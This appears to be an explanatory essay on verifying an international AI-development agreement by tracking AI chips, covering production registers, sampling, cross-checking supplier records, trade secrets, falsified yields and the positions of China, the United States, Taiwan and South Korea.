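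In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a register of production sites and a chain of custody in which each company documents the transfer and storage of components. They count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, and think inspecting these factories, including auditing their inventories, would be feasible within a year.

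They are less sure about tracking raw materials, which may not be specific enough to AI. SMIC makes phone chips on the same lines as Huawei's Ascend AI chips, so its purchases of silicon and chemicals would reveal little about how many Ascends it made.

Once chips are on a list, inspectors can check it by sampling. In Baker's scheme, they pick identifiers at random and the operator has to produce those chips. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

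1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This works for a list of almost any size, but it can't find chips that were never on the list. Ordinary serial numbers can also be copied, so Scher and Thiergart suggest identifiers based on a secret key or a physical feature of each chip. They expect those to take one to three years to develop.

### Reconstructing what factories have already made

A camera installed at a factory exit can't record chips that have already left. Scher and Thiergart expect existing chips to be harder to track than new ones because there are millions of them and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

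For existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors spot-check samples of past sales data instead of reading all of it. This would protect commercial information, but, as with sampling from a list of chips, inspectors could confirm that recorded sales took place but could not detect sales that a company had left out.

Comparing totals from different companies is a better test. Suppose Meta left 100,000 MTIA 400s out of its declaration. Each has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, so TSMC's records would show about 200,000 more dies than Meta's declaration accounted for, and the memory makers' records would show about 800,000 more stacks. Meta would have to persuade several companies to change their records, or claim that the parts had failed or were in storage, and inspectors could check that claim.

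The same approach would work for many of Huawei's older chips. TSMC and Samsung could provide their own figures for how many dies and memory stacks Huawei received, to replace the estimates. Inspectors would then have a much firmer limit on how many Ascends Huawei could have built from those parts, though not on how many it built from Chinese parts.

Chips that are unfinished when the agreement starts also complicate the count. The draft gives each country 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, including types, quantities and locations. An Ascend takes about eight months to make, so at the deadline SMIC would still be working on wafers it started before the agreement. Inspectors would need to take stock of the production lines and warehouses on the first day, then count unfinished chips only when they were completed. Otherwise, some chips could appear in both the baseline and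 the count of new production, and others in neither.

### Trade secrets

TSMC left the industry's old wafer survey to keep its capacity figures secret, and it would be even more reluctant to show its yields to inspectors from China, whose foundries are trying to catch up with it. Customers have secrets too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design files.

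Counting chips doesn't require those files, so an agreement could keep them off limits. Scher and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute forbids its staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn at work. Baker adds that countries have accepted greater risks before. Nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

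These precedents are encouraging, but a confidentiality rule won't stop an inspector who is also a spy from passing on secrets. Baker's optimism depends on developing secret-protecting inspection methods before an agreement requires them.

The objection is stronger for past than for future production. An inspector at the exit of a packaging plant can count finished accelerators without learning the yield. Reconstructing last year's output from wafers requires old test results, which are among the foundry's most sensitive data. As a compromise, auditors from a third country could read the records and report only the number of chips of each type, though both sides would have to trust the auditors.

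### False records

A foundry could hide chips by underreporting its yield, even if its wafer count were accurate. If SMIC used 5,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950 and reported a 30% yield when the true figure was 60%, it could set aside enough dies for 1.3 million accelerators a year, before packaging losses.

Inspectors could require foundries to keep rejected dies, then retest a sample and watch the rest being destroyed. The draft by Scher and colleagues already treats broken accelerators as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. If a foundry has already thrown away the rejected dies from past production, inspectors would have to rely on the old test data and on whether the number of memory stacks is consistent with the reported number of working chips.

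One advantage of old records is that companies made them to run their factories and bill customers, probably without thinking about a treaty. They would become less trustworthy once negotiations began and companies had a reason to edit them. Governments could reduce this risk by having companies deposit sealed copies early, before anyone had agreed who could open them.

### State control of Chinese factories

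Comparing companies' records works best when the companies have different interests. TSMC, Samsung and Google are in three countries, so it would be hard for any one government to make them all falsify their records to match. China's government could pressure SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and Huawei at the same time, so matching numbers from those three would be weaker evidence.

Nuclear inspections had a similar weakness. An early version of the system concentrated on declared sites, and Baker finds that it repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, it learned about them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. An agreement would therefore have to combine access to SMIC's books with intelligence work and the right to inspect other sites at short notice.

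China would have similar doubts about the United States, which could try to keep chips for a classified programme. Scher and colleagues reply that even a secret programme has probably bought its chips through traceable suppliers. That argument is fairly strong for American chips made by TSMC, but weaker for chips made entirely within one country.

### Countries whose chips are made abroad

Most American accelerators come from Taiwan and contain South Korean memory. China would have to open its own leading factories to foreign inspectors, while the United States would mostly ask Taiwan and South Korea to open theirs. China could reasonably call that unequal. It would also have to rely on records from Taiwan, which it doesn't recognise as a country.

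Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing it, much as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This might solve the diplomatic problem, but Taiwan and South Korea would still bear much of the cost of monitoring chips that mostly belong to American companies, and would probably want something in return.

In other ways, an agreement would expose the United States more than China. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so American companies would have far more data centres to open to inspectors than Chinese ones. The United States also can't change TSMC's or Samsung's records on its own, so an American declaration would be easier to check than a Chinese one.

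The rule that production must stop wherever monitoring is impossible would also hurt the United States more than China. If Taiwan refused to let inspectors in, American companies would lose most of their supply of new accelerators, while SMIC could keep making Ascend chips as long as China accepted monitoring.
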